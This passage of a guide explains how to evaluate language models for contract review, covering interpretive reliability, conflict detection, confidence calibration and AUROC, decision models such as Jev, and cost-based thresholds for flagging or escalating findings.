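In the broadest of these tests, *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) put 138 insurance scenarios to 15 models, each in nine wordings that varied, for instance, by reversing "yes or no" or adding a negative. Out of 2,070 combinations of scenario and model, only nine produced the same answer to all nine wordings. That makes the models look worse than they were, because most were small and some of the wordings contained double negatives that people also find hard. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Still, a lawyer who asked only once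 could not have known whether a different wording would have changed the answer.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) call this problem the reliability gap and distinguish it from an epistemic gap. The epistemic gap is that even if a model always gave the same answer, someone would still have to show that the answer measures what the words mean to the people who use them. They argue that supporters of using models to interpret legal texts have not shown this, and that persuasive legal prose is no substitute, because a model can produce it without any legal reasoning.

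### Testing models on hidden terms

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, August 2026) replied to that objection. The researchers took signed contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and described a dispute that the term would have settled. People and models then picked the hidden term from four options. Because the researchers knew what the parties had written, they could mark every answer right or wrong. Members of the public were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and the models 88% of the time. On another 119 recent commercial contracts, the models scored 87%.

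The models did use the contract they were given. When the researchers rewrote the agreements to favour the other party, the models' answers shifted, and they picked the original term only 60% of the time. But they also scored 68% with no contract at all, from general knowledge of such deals. A tool could therefore give a plausible and often correct answer about Schedule 4 without having the schedule, and nothing in the answer would show that it was a guess.

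This experiment makes it hard to dismiss models as interpreters. However, one of the four options was always right, so the experiment did not test whether a model can recognise when a contract leaves a point open. The researchers limit their argument to cases in which the parties "did not deliberately disagree". The parties had also written each hidden term themselves, so the rest of the document may have contained clues that would not exist for a point they never discussed.

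The models were at least 95% accurate on standard documents such as promissory notes, but only 61% accurate on indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Where the parties had chosen unusual terms, accuracy was about 60%. Hoffman reports that all six models got the same five contracts wrong, each of which reversed the usual market position. Checking whether several models agree would not have caught those errors, and clients pay lawyers to notice that kind of term.

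### Whether a model can detect ambiguity

Scher tested this more directly, using GPT-4 Turbo and eight cases in which a federal appeals court had ruled on whether a legal text was ambiguous. Two involved contracts. For each case, the model answered a hundred versions of a yes-or-no question about the disputed meaning, on a scale from 0 for no to 100 for yes. Scher took an average near the middle of the scale as a sign of ambiguity and one near either end as a sign of clarity. The model differed from the majority of the judges in four of the eight cases, according to the paper's comparison table, although Scher gives the number as three at one point in the text.

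Some of the agreement was accidental. In a dispute over whether Amazon had to pay workers for time spent in security queues, the court found the law ambiguous and the model's average score was 66. But the individual scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100. Changes in the question moved the model from one firm answer to another, which the average hid. A tax case counted as a match because the model and the majority both treated the text as clear, but they read it in opposite ways. The model and the court disagreed in a crop-insurance case, where the model averaged 98 on a phrase that the court found genuinely ambiguous.

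Eight cases is a very small sample, and GPT-4 Turbo is far behind the models in current tools. The model also answered a short question, while the judges had full arguments and the surrounding law. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do with the whole contract. It does show that asking for a score and treating the middle of the scale as "ambiguous" is a poor method.

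A more promising approach is to ask the model for the readings themselves. Waldon and colleagues recommend using models to find arguments that a judge may have overlooked, and leaving the judge to decide between them. A contract tool could ask for the best case for each side's reading of "claim", with the words that support it. But a question that assumes several meanings will usually produce several. When Waldon and colleagues asked what kinds of meanings people associate with "physically restrained", the model listed six, including feelings of being held back emotionally. The tool should drop any reading that does not fit the contract's words or would not change the result, or the lawyer will soon learn to ignore its flags.

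### Finding clauses that conflict

A conflict between two clauses is hard to see when they are thirty pages apart. *CONTRAVIS* (Sante, Lima and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tries to solve this by bringing related paragraphs together. The software links two paragraphs if one refers to the other by number or if their wording is similar enough in meaning. It gives groups of linked paragraphs to a language model, GPT-4.1, which looks for contradictions and must quote the exact words on each side. The lawyer sees the passages side by side and can mark each pair as a true contradiction, a false one, or an exception or refinement.

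The researchers planted five contradictions in each of four contracts and compared ContraVis with the same model reading the text without the links:

| Length of contract | Found by the model alone | Found by ContraVis |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pages | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 31 pages | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 47 pages | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 55 pages | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

ContraVis also reported 13 pairs that the researchers had not planted, compared with 6 for the model alone. Some of these may have been real problems in the original contracts. With and without the links, a little over half of the reported pairs were planted contradictions, so the links helped the model find more of them without much loss of precision.

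The comparison probably makes ContraVis look better than it is. The researchers used the same kind of links to choose the paragraphs for the planted contradictions, so the conflicts lay where the tool was built to search. Real drafting errors may not follow those links. In the supply agreement, the software would connect the exception to the notice rules because the exception cites their number, and a lawyer who saw the two together would notice the mistake. But the software might not find the obligation the drafter meant.

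Three contract lawyers from one large Brazilian firm then tried ContraVis for about half an hour each. All three agreed it would be useful for real contract review, and they liked comparing the conflicting passages in context. Only one would use it in their own work. Another was neutral, and the third preferred a tool the firm already had. The researchers did not count how often the lawyers judged a reported contradiction correctly, or compare them with lawyers who worked without the tool. The trial is therefore evidence that the display appeals to lawyers, but it does not show whether the display improves their review.

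One of the lawyers noticed that ContraVis sometimes reported a rule and its exception as a contradiction. Contracts contain many such pairs. For example, a liability cap and its exceptions appear to conflict if a reader ignores the words "except as provided in". So the test for a conflict has to include whether another term gives one clause priority.

### Why one confidence score is not enough

ContraVis also shows a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each contradiction. The model generates the score itself, and Sante and colleagues advise lawyers to use it only to decide which contradictions to review first. Even a score that tracked errors well would not show the reason for the doubt.

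Suppose a tool gives two findings a score of 0.6. The first is that the liability cap depends on the date of the event, and its score might mean that six in ten lawyers would read the clause that way. The second is that payment is due in 30 days, but the scan is blurred and the number could be 80. A clean copy would push the second score close to 0 or 1 but wouldn't change the first, because the clause's wording is ambiguous. A lawyer who saw only 0.6 beside each finding could spend an hour rereading the cap, or send the partner a question that a better scan would have answered.

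A high score can also mislead. Purushothama and colleagues describe a home insurance policy that covered damage from a "flow of water from an internal source". In their scenario, a sculptor filled a bath with paint, and it leaked. GPT-4's probability for "covered" was 0.85 higher than its probability for "not covered", but only 17% of the people who judged the scenario thought the policy applied.

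Comparing several lawyers' answers helps separate the two problems. If five lawyers independently read a clause the same way and the tool reads it differently, the tool has probably misread it. If three choose the date of the event and two choose the date of the notice, the clause is probably open to dispute. Recording only the majority's answer, as many benchmarks do, would make the minority look mistaken and teach the tool that the clause is clear. Asking each lawyer whether the other reading is reasonable also helps, because all five might prefer one reading and still expect an opponent to argue for the other.

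A single lawyer cannot reliably judge this. Experiments that Waldon and colleagues cite suggest that people reading legal documents overestimate how many others share their interpretation. Judges also disagreed with others on the same court about whether the text was ambiguous in three of Scher's eight cases.

Experts can agree and still be wrong. One of the contracts with hidden terms was a supply agreement between a bottle maker and a drinks company. The drinks company had forecast a large order and then refused delivery, and the hidden clause let the bottle maker charge for the stock. Only 37.5% of the lawyers answered that it could charge, compared with 61.6% of the public. Hoffman explains that the lawyers who got it wrong mostly chose the industry norm they knew, that a buyer pays only for signed purchase orders. Anyone who uses lawyers' answers to judge a tool should therefore ask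 them to quote the words they relied on, which makes it easier to spot answers based on what such contracts usually say.

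## Obtain a confidence score that tracks errors

A confidence score can help a lawyer decide which findings to check first for misreadings, though it does not give the reason for a doubt. If a tool reads "fees paid" in the supply agreement as "fees payable", that finding should score lower than a correct finding on governing law. Whether it does depends largely on how the tool produces the score. The tool can use the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, a confidence figure the model outputs when prompted, or the agreement between repeated runs. Since September 2026, it can also use a commercial decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer and writes no text.

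### How to measure a score

Suppose a tool produces 100 findings on a firm's past contracts, and the firm's lawyers mark each one right or wrong.

| Confidence score | Findings | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of findings that prove correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Findings with similar scores are grouped together, and the error is the average gap between each group's average score and the share of its findings that are correct, with larger groups given more weight. Here the tool is overconfident by ten percentage points in every group, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.10.

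Suppose a second tool gives every finding a score of 0.77. Since 77 of the 100 findings are right, its calibration error is zero. But the 23 wrong findings have the same score as the right ones, so the lawyer can't tell from the scores which to check.

That tool lacks discrimination, the ability of the scores to separate correct findings from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. The first tool's findings form 77 × 23 = 1,771 pairs of one correct and one wrong finding. The correct finding has the higher score in 819 pairs and the scores tie in 673, so AUROC is (819 + 336.5) / 1,771, or about 0.65. The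 second tool's AUROC is 0.5.

A confidence score with an AUROC of 0.65 helps modestly. A lawyer who checks the 40 findings scored below 0.95 will see 14 of the 23 errors, compared with about nine in 40 findings chosen at random. The remaining nine errors have a score of 0.95, and a busy lawyer is least likely to check findings with that score.

A tool's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its confidence scores separate correct answers from errors. *System Switch* (2026) compared five models that answered between 54% and 60% of a set of questions correctly. Their AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two most accurate models had the least informative scores. A buyer should ask for AUROC as well as accuracy and calibration error, and should give AUROC more weight than calibration error because calibration error is easier to fix. *VERDICT* (2026), a study of data extraction from forms, first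 selects a scoring method by how well it ranks errors, then recalibrates the scores.

Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for decision models, compares each calibration error with the error a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. For the 100 findings above, that chance error is about 0.04. An error of 0.10 therefore probably reflects real miscalibration, but if a vendor reported 0.05 on the same number of findings, that would be little evidence either way.

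### The probability of the answer's tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If a question has a fixed list of answers, software can turn these probabilities into a confidence score. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) describes one way to do this. The prompt lists the options by number and asks only for the number of the best one. The software supplies the opening words of the reply, so that a number should come next, and reads the probability of each number.

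For the liability cap, the model might give a probability of 0.60 to "date of the event", 0.20 to "date of the notice" and 0.05 to "the agreement does not settle it". The remaining 0.15 belongs to tokens not on the list. Dividing each figure by the total for the listed options, 0.85, gives 0.71, 0.24 and 0.06. Li and Wagle used this method with a small model they had not trained for the purpose, and measured a calibration error of 0.057 on 231 general test questions.

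Free-text findings are harder to score. "Liability is capped at twelve months' fees" contains many tokens, so the software has to average their probabilities or take the lowest. Either figure partly measures how predictable the wording is. The word "months" is almost certain after "twelve", whether or not the cap is twelve months' fees. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends testing confidence on the unit people will use. In contract review, that unit is the whole finding.

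Token probabilities did poorly in a test on contracts. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) tested ten open models on ContractNLI, a public collection of contracts with statements about their contents. The test set has 123 contracts with 17 statements each, or 2,091 judgments. For each judgment, the model wrote an explanation and then a label: supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The paper checked whether the label's tokens had higher probabilities when the label was right, separately for each of the three correct labels, and ran the whole test three times.

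Only two models, Gemma-4 E2B and Gemma-4 E4B, showed a statistically significant difference for every label, and they were right on only 68.8% and 74.6% of statements. Four others showed a significant difference for one or two labels. Four more showed no significant difference for any label, including Gemma-4 26B, which was the most accurate model at 81.2%.

The test may have been too strict for some models. Only 220 of the statements were contradictions, so a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance in one of the three runs. The researchers also used compressed models that run on ordinary computers, and large commercial models may behave differently. The order of the output may also be a cause. Once a model has written an explanation that supports "contradicted", it is nearly certain to give that label, even if the explanation is wrong about the clause. A developer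 can check for this by asking for the label first and comparing its probabilities with those from the original order.

Some developers can't use this method at all, because not every model exposes its token probabilities.

### A number the model states

A tool can ask any model how confident it is, which probably explains the method's appeal. But the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the number is unreliable and changes with the phrasing of the request. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states its main finding in its title, but it also reports a more encouraging result. When the models could decline to answer, they declined more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right, in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset.

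*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a legal test in which some questions had no correct option. GPT-6 Luna often picked an option anyway, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 0.91. Over 1,000 questions, its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models.

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested the confidence that AI systems state when answering questions about Indian contract law. They wrote 60 short disputes based on decided cases, leaving out the names and dates, and gave them to the public versions of three systems in early 2026. Each system had to give a verdict, the legal authority for it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 as a high-confidence error.

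| System | Right | Wrong | High-confidence errors | Share of all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

Meta AI gave all its wrong verdicts a confidence score of at least 9, so a lawyer who checked only the verdicts scored below 9 would have caught none of the errors.

All three systems did worst on ten cases about recent law, mostly a 2018 amendment that made it easier to get a court order forcing the other side to perform a contract. In one case, a buyer had hired someone else to finish the job without first giving the seller the 30 days' written notice that the amended law requires. Perplexity made up a seven-day notice period. John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments outweigh the newer rule in the models' output, but acknowledge that their test can't establish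 the cause.

The prompt may have inflated the confidence figures by telling each system to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. As the researchers note, the high-confidence error rate doesn't measure calibration, because it also depends on accuracy. A system that always reported a confidence of 10 would have a high-confidence error rate equal to its overall error rate. Sixty cases are too few for precise rates, and the researchers couldn't identify the model behind Meta AI. The test also covered questions of law, whereas many findings in contract review concern only what a document says.

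John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. About 79% had come across a case citation that an AI system had invented. Students who had seen several rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. Seeing errors may lead people to check more, but people who check more also find more errors, and a one-time survey cannot separate these effects. The students were a convenience sample and reported their own habits. They did not see the 60 verdicts, so the survey does not show whether a confidence score of 9 out of 10 would have persuaded them.

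### Agreement across repeated runs

The tool can also run the same question several times and use the share of runs that give the most common answer as its confidence score. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) used five runs on invoices and order forms, so four matching answers would give a score of 0.8. The tool has to treat "£1.2 million" and "£1,200,000" as the same answer, or it will report disagreement that doesn't exist.

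Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agreement on ContractNLI in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*. They took one statement from each of 93 contracts and asked four models about it twelve times, three times with each of four versions of the request. The versions differed in whether the model saw the other 16 statements, whether it had to answer those too, and where the chosen statement came in the requested output. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

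| Model | Gave the same answer twelve times | Right when all twelve agreed | Share of answers right when they did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 of 93 | 70 of 76 (92%) | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 of 93 | 64 of 72 (89%) | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 of 93 | 66 of 77 (86%) | 56% |
| Jev 1.13 | 84 of 93 | 67 of 84 (80%) | 33% |

Every model was right far more often when its answers matched across runs, so lawyers have good reason to check any finding that changes between runs. But twelve matching answers do not justify a confidence score of 1.0, because between 8% and 20% of unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the model. Jev's answers matched most often and were the least accurate when they did.

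This method therefore could not detect many of the errors. Statements on which the model gave the same wrong answer twelve times accounted for 42% of Claude Sonnet 5's wrong answers and 74% of Jev's. Taking a majority vote among three runs did not help either. It changed accuracy by −1.0 to +0.4 percentage points, all within the margin of error.

In 13 of its 17 repeated errors, Jev marked a statement as supported or contradicted when the contract did not address it. Some of the repeated errors may be mistakes in the official labels, as may have happened in the earlier experiment on non-disclosure agreements.

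A developer should also vary the form of the question between runs. On a separate set of 30 statements, Zhang and colleagues sent the same request twelve times for each statement. Gemini 3.5 Flash never changed its answer on any statement and was right on 25, so agreement could not identify any of its five errors. When the researchers varied the request, its answers changed on three statements. Claude Sonnet 5's answers changed on one statement with identical requests and on seven with varied ones.

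Repeated runs are inexpensive for short contracts. One run of Claude Sonnet 5 over all 17 statements cost about 1.1 cents per contract, so twelve runs would cost about 14 cents.

### Decision models

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, which it calls a System One model after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thinking. Other researchers prefer "decision model" or "typed decision model". Software sends Jev a document and one or more questions, each with its permitted answers, and Jev returns a probability for every answer. A question can offer up to 255 named options, a scale of up to ten levels, or yes and no.

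For the supply agreement, a developer could ask whether the cap depends on the date of the event or the date of the notice, or whether the agreement leaves this unsettled. The third option is essential because the probabilities always add up to 1 across the options supplied. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) states that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". This is true in the sense that Jev can't invent a clause or a citation, but it can still give a high probability to the wrong option.

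TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release. They found clear gains in speed and cost, but no evidence that the format itself makes answers more accurate than reading an ordinary model's option probabilities. On ContractNLI, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy of 77.4% for Jev and 83.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Jev costing about a thirty-seventh as much. Jev also gives no quotation or explanation to support its answers. In contract review, it is probably most useful as a cheap second check on another model's written findings.

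The evidence on Jev's calibration is mixed. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.028 over 279,925 multiple-choice answers. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) found errors from 0.032 to 0.365, depending on the task. The first paper also found Jev's multiple-choice probabilities well calibrated and its yes-or-no probabilities slightly too low, whereas *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) found multiple choice the worse calibrated of the two.

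Sharma and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities were too low, but that they separated its right answers from its wrong ones at least as well as the other models' did on every question in the main test. A more serious weakness was that Jev could return a high probability when it lacked information it needed. In one task, it had to set the priority of a customer's request, which depended partly on the customer's tier. When the researchers deleted the tier, two priorities fitted equally well, yet Jev gave the one it chose an average probability of 0.89. Some open decision models split their probability between the two. If Jev does the same on contracts as it did in this task, it could return a high score for an answer that depends on the missing Schedule 4.

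Jev soon had competitors. Microsoft released its own decision model in October (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*), and developers have published open models with the same interface. TypeSafe has also updated Jev, but a newer version isn't necessarily more consistent when the answer options are rearranged. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested two versions on the same questions, with the options arranged in eight ways. Jev 1.13 got 845 questions wrong in the original arrangement and 1,076 wrong in at least one of the eight. Jev 1.14 got 840 and 1,079 wrong, respectively.

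### Recalibrate on the firm's own contracts

A firm can correct miscalibrated scores using contracts it has already reviewed. It runs the tool on them, has lawyers mark each finding right or wrong, and uses the results to adjust future scores. In the example of 100 findings, it could replace a score of 0.95 with 0.85, 0.80 with 0.70, and 0.60 with 0.50.

When scores can take many values, developers often use temperature scaling. For a score that estimates the probability that a finding is right, this means converting the score to odds, taking the logarithm, dividing by a number called the temperature, and converting back. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. A temperature of 1.7 turns the three scores in the example into 0.85, 0.69 and 0.56, and reduces the calibration error from 0.10 to about 0.01. This reduced error is optimistic because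 the example uses the same findings to choose the temperature and to test it, so a firm should set some contracts aside for the test.

Recalibration often works well on similar data. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), it cut calibration error on multiple-choice questions from 0.188 to 0.033. The model was right 67.8% of the time, and recalibration lowered its average confidence from 0.865 to 0.698.

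However, the correction does not change the order of the findings. In the worked example, AUROC is still 0.65 afterwards, and the nine errors that had the top score still have it. *MedJev* (2026) found the same with medical data, where recalibration changed the probabilities but not AUROC. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a model that had scored 184 answers at 0.99 or above, although 33 of them were wrong. After recalibration, the average score for these answers was 0.83, close to the share that were right. A lawyer would have better warning about the group as a whole, but would still have to check all 184 answers to find the 33 errors.

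When the firm decides how many findings to label, it should also consider how many contracts they come from. Forty supply agreements drafted from one template will contain nearly the same liability clause, and a tool that misreads the clause in one agreement will probably misread it in all of them. These agreements therefore give much less information than forty from different drafters.

Where lawyers disagree about a finding, the firm can use the share who chose each answer as the target for the model's confidence. If three of five lawyers chose the date of the event for the liability cap, the target for that answer would be 0.6. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (2026) takes this approach by comparing a model's probabilities with the spread of people's answers.

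### Why scores shift

A correction fitted to one set of questions and contracts can fail on another, partly because results depend on how the question is worded and what the answer options are called. When Sharma and colleagues reworded the rule for setting priorities in several ways without changing its meaning, Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment in which Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581 when the labels "yes" and "no" were swapped but the definitions attached to them were kept. A firm should therefore settle the wording of each playbook question before it starts labelling, and repeat the test whenever someone edits a question.

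Clause type can matter as much. Suppose a tool gives a score of 0.80 to 100 findings on governing law and 100 on indemnities. If 95 of the first group and 65 of the second are right, the overall share of correct findings is 0.80 and the calibration error is zero. Yet the score is 15 points too low for governing law and 15 too high for indemnities. This pattern has appeared in tests on other material. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a model with an overall calibration error of 0.045 had an error of 0.312 on questions about dates and times.

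A single temperature can't repair this example, because it would need to raise one group's scores and lower the other's. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), using one temperature for all subjects improved the smallest model's calibration on legal questions but doubled its error on financial ones, from 1.50% to 3.06%. The paper recommends a separate correction for each subject. A firm could do the same for each clause type if it has enough labelled examples. It will have plenty for governing law but perhaps very few for unusual indemnities, where models were much less accurate in the earlier experiment with hidden terms. For those clauses, it may be safer to show no score than to use a correction fitted to clauses that the tool reads well.

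Confidence scores can become less reliable on new templates because the tool's accuracy can change while its scores stay much the same. A firm might calibrate its tool on agreements that its own lawyers drafted, then use it on a supplier's draft with different headings and definitions. No published study seems to have measured this with contract templates, but the results from other fields are discouraging. In *Narrow Decision Models*, a temperature fitted to artificial questions made the probabilities worse on a public dataset. *MedJev* fitted a temperature to one set of medical exam questions and applied it to two others. The calibration error rose from 0.028 to 0.038 on one and fell slightly from 0.063 to 0.061 on the other.

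Firms that work across borders face a further risk because confidence scores can vary by language. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* cites a study in which a single confidence cut-off let decision models handle a smaller share of requests in every other language tested than in English.

The vendor can also change the model. Tang and Zheng recommend recording the exact version and date of every test, because a hosted model may change while its name stays the same. If a firm also records which templates and question wordings its correction came from, it can tell when a new supplier's draft or a software update has taken the tool outside the conditions it was tested in. Until lawyers have marked a fresh sample, they should use the scores on such a draft only to rank the findings, because a score of 0.95 may not mean that 95 in 100 findings with that score are right.

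## Decide when to answer, flag, abstain or escalate

Even with a well-calibrated confidence score, someone has to decide how high a score must be before a lawyer can accept a finding without checking it. The decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with the effort of checking.

Suppose a review takes one unit of a lawyer's time, and an unreviewed wrong finding does as much harm as losing k units. If a finding has probability p of being right, accepting it without review has an expected loss of (1 − p) × k, and reviewing it has a loss of 1. Accepting is better when p is above 1 − 1/k. If k is 10, the lawyer should accept only findings that are more than 90% likely to be right. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) states the same rule for predictions of court decisions. Some researchers count the time spent on a review as a loss only when the finding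 was right, which makes the threshold k/(k + 1), or 0.91 instead of 0.90 when k is 10.

### The rule applied to 100 findings

In the example of 100 findings, the 60 with a score of 0.95 pass the test at k = 10, but nine of them are wrong.

| Confidence score | Findings | Wrong | Cost of accepting all, at k = 10 | Cost of reviewing all | Accept only if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 9 | 90 | 60 | 6.7 |
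| 0.80 | 30 | 9 | 90 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 10 | 2.0 |

A firm that applied the rule to the raw scores would accept the top group and review the rest, at a total cost of 130, compared with 100 for reviewing everything. The rule leads to the more expensive choice because the scores are ten percentage points too high. Recalibration lowers the top group's score from 0.95 to 0.85, below the threshold, so the firm reviews all 100 findings.

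This calculation assumes that a review catches every error. Reviewing the top group costs 60 and saves 10 for each error caught, so it is worthwhile only if the lawyer catches more than six of the nine errors. Participants in the experiment on non-disclosure agreements fell far short of that rate, whereas the law students who checked court files caught most of their tool's mistakes. A firm whose reviewers miss most errors pays for the reviews and still bears most of the losses, so it should improve its reviews before adding more.

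The same reviewer may also catch fewer errors late in the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that considers a reviewer's recent right and wrong decisions before handing over another case. It allocated work better than earlier methods in tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech. Nobody appears to have tried it on contracts.

### Clauses of different value

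A contract needs different values of k for different errors. Suppose a review costs £50 of a lawyer's time. A wrong address for notices might cost £250 to correct, so k is 5 and the threshold is 0.80. A missed renewal deadline might cost £2,500, so k is 50 and the threshold is 0.98. A wrong liability cap could cost £900,000, but only if a large enough dispute arises. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected loss is £9,000, so k is 180 and the threshold is 0.994.

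k also rises when a review becomes cheaper. A lawyer can confirm the governing law from a quoted clause in a few seconds, so it makes sense to look even when the score is very high.

When a lawyer has time to review only some findings, the best ones to check first are those with the largest expected loss, (1 − p) × k. A liability cap with a score of 0.95 has an expected loss of 9 units, while a notice address with a score of 0.60 has an expected loss of 2. Reviewing in order of confidence alone, lowest first, would put the address ahead of the cap.

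*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that hands some cases to reviewers with limited capacity and learns from their verdicts how often the model is right at each confidence level. It receives verdicts only on the cases it hands over. Similarly, a firm whose lawyers never check high-scoring findings won't find out how many of them are wrong. Checking a small random sample of those findings would let the firm estimate this.

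### From two responses to four

A tool can answer plainly, flag the finding, abstain, or escalate the question to someone else. For any response that includes a finding, the expected cost is the time people spend plus (1 − p) × k × the share of errors they miss.

Suppose that a flag costs one unit of time and the lawyer then misses 20% of errors. Escalation to a specialist costs three units, and the specialist misses 5%. For a finding with a 0.9 probability of being right, the expected costs are:

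| Clause | k | Answer | Flag | Escalate | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address for notices | 5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 | Answer |
| Renewal deadline | 50 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | Flag |
| Liability cap | 180 | 18.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 | Escalate |

Whether to flag or escalate the cap depends on how well the reviewing lawyer can resolve the doubt. If the only question is whether the clause refers to fees *paid* or fees *payable*, the lawyer can check one line and might miss only 2% of errors. A flag would then cost about 1.4, less than escalation. If the question is when a claim arises under the governing law, a general commercial lawyer might miss far more than 20% of errors, and escalating to a specialist is worth the money.

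The table omits abstention because the tool has no reliable value for p when it lacks the material to answer. A model can still return a high score in that case, as Jev did when researchers deleted the customer's tier, so the tool cannot use a score threshold to decide when to abstain.

*Contract2Plan* (2026) describes software that turns supply contracts into purchasing plans, with a policy that depends on the type of clause. The software can apply routine terms such as minimum orders and lead times automatically, but asks a person to confirm them if it has probably missed part of the contract. It sends penalty clauses with exceptions to a lawyer when they are ambiguous. It also asks for confirmation when no passage supports a value, or when a conflict remains over an exception or an unclear cross-reference. The broken reference to Section 9 would therefore need confirmation whatever its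 score.

### When none of the available answers is correct

Thresholds are of little use if a model confidently chooses an answer when it should choose none. Demir tested this in *Commit or Abstain?*, using 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cited an earlier case, and the model had to pick which of five holdings, or legal points, the case was cited for. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was a sixth option, that none of the holdings applied.

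A model makes a wrong commitment when it picks a holding although none on the list is correct, and a false abstention when it chooses "none" although the correct holding is on the list. The six generative models made wrong commitments in 38% to 86% of the cases where no listed holding was correct. The table shows four of these models and the four decision models in the test.

| Model | Type | Wrong commitments | False abstentions |
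|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision model | 60.8% | 9.5% |

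Jev made the fewest wrong commitments, but it also declined to answer about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. On the same test, pplx-decider was more accurate than Jev, 73.1% to 63.9%, but made almost twice as many wrong commitments, so accuracy alone does not show which tool makes fewer of them.

Changing the threshold on a decision model's probability for "none" can also adjust how often the model abstains. When Demir matched pplx-decider's false abstention rate to Gemini's, pplx-decider recognised 57.7% of the passages with no correct holding, compared with 43.5% at its own setting and 62.2% for Gemini.

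### Requiring two models to agree

Demir then combined the two types of model. Under one policy, the tool accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the passage to a person if it did not. On 3,720 passages that played no part in setting up the policies, the results were:

| | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |
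| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary review | 3.0% | 12.7% |

The second model added about 1% to the computing cost. Whether it is worth using depends on k, the harm of a wrong citation relative to that of an unnecessary review. Per 100 passages, Gemini alone produces 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 unnecessary reviews, while the pair produces 9.4 and 12.7. Total harm is therefore 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 for the pair, so the pair is better if k is above about 1.1. At k = 10, the totals are 187 for Gemini alone and 107 for the pair.

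The scoring slightly overstates the pair's performance because it doesn't count a review if the correct holding was missing, although a lawyer still spends time on it. If every extra review counted, the break-even k could be as high as 2.1. That is still low for legal work, where a wrong citation can lead to sanctions and an unnecessary review takes the time needed to look something up. However, Demir knows of no measurement of k in legal research and presents 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations.

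At k = 5, some combination of models was best for every pair tested. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the passages to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less. A firm that sets a high k should expect to review many passages.
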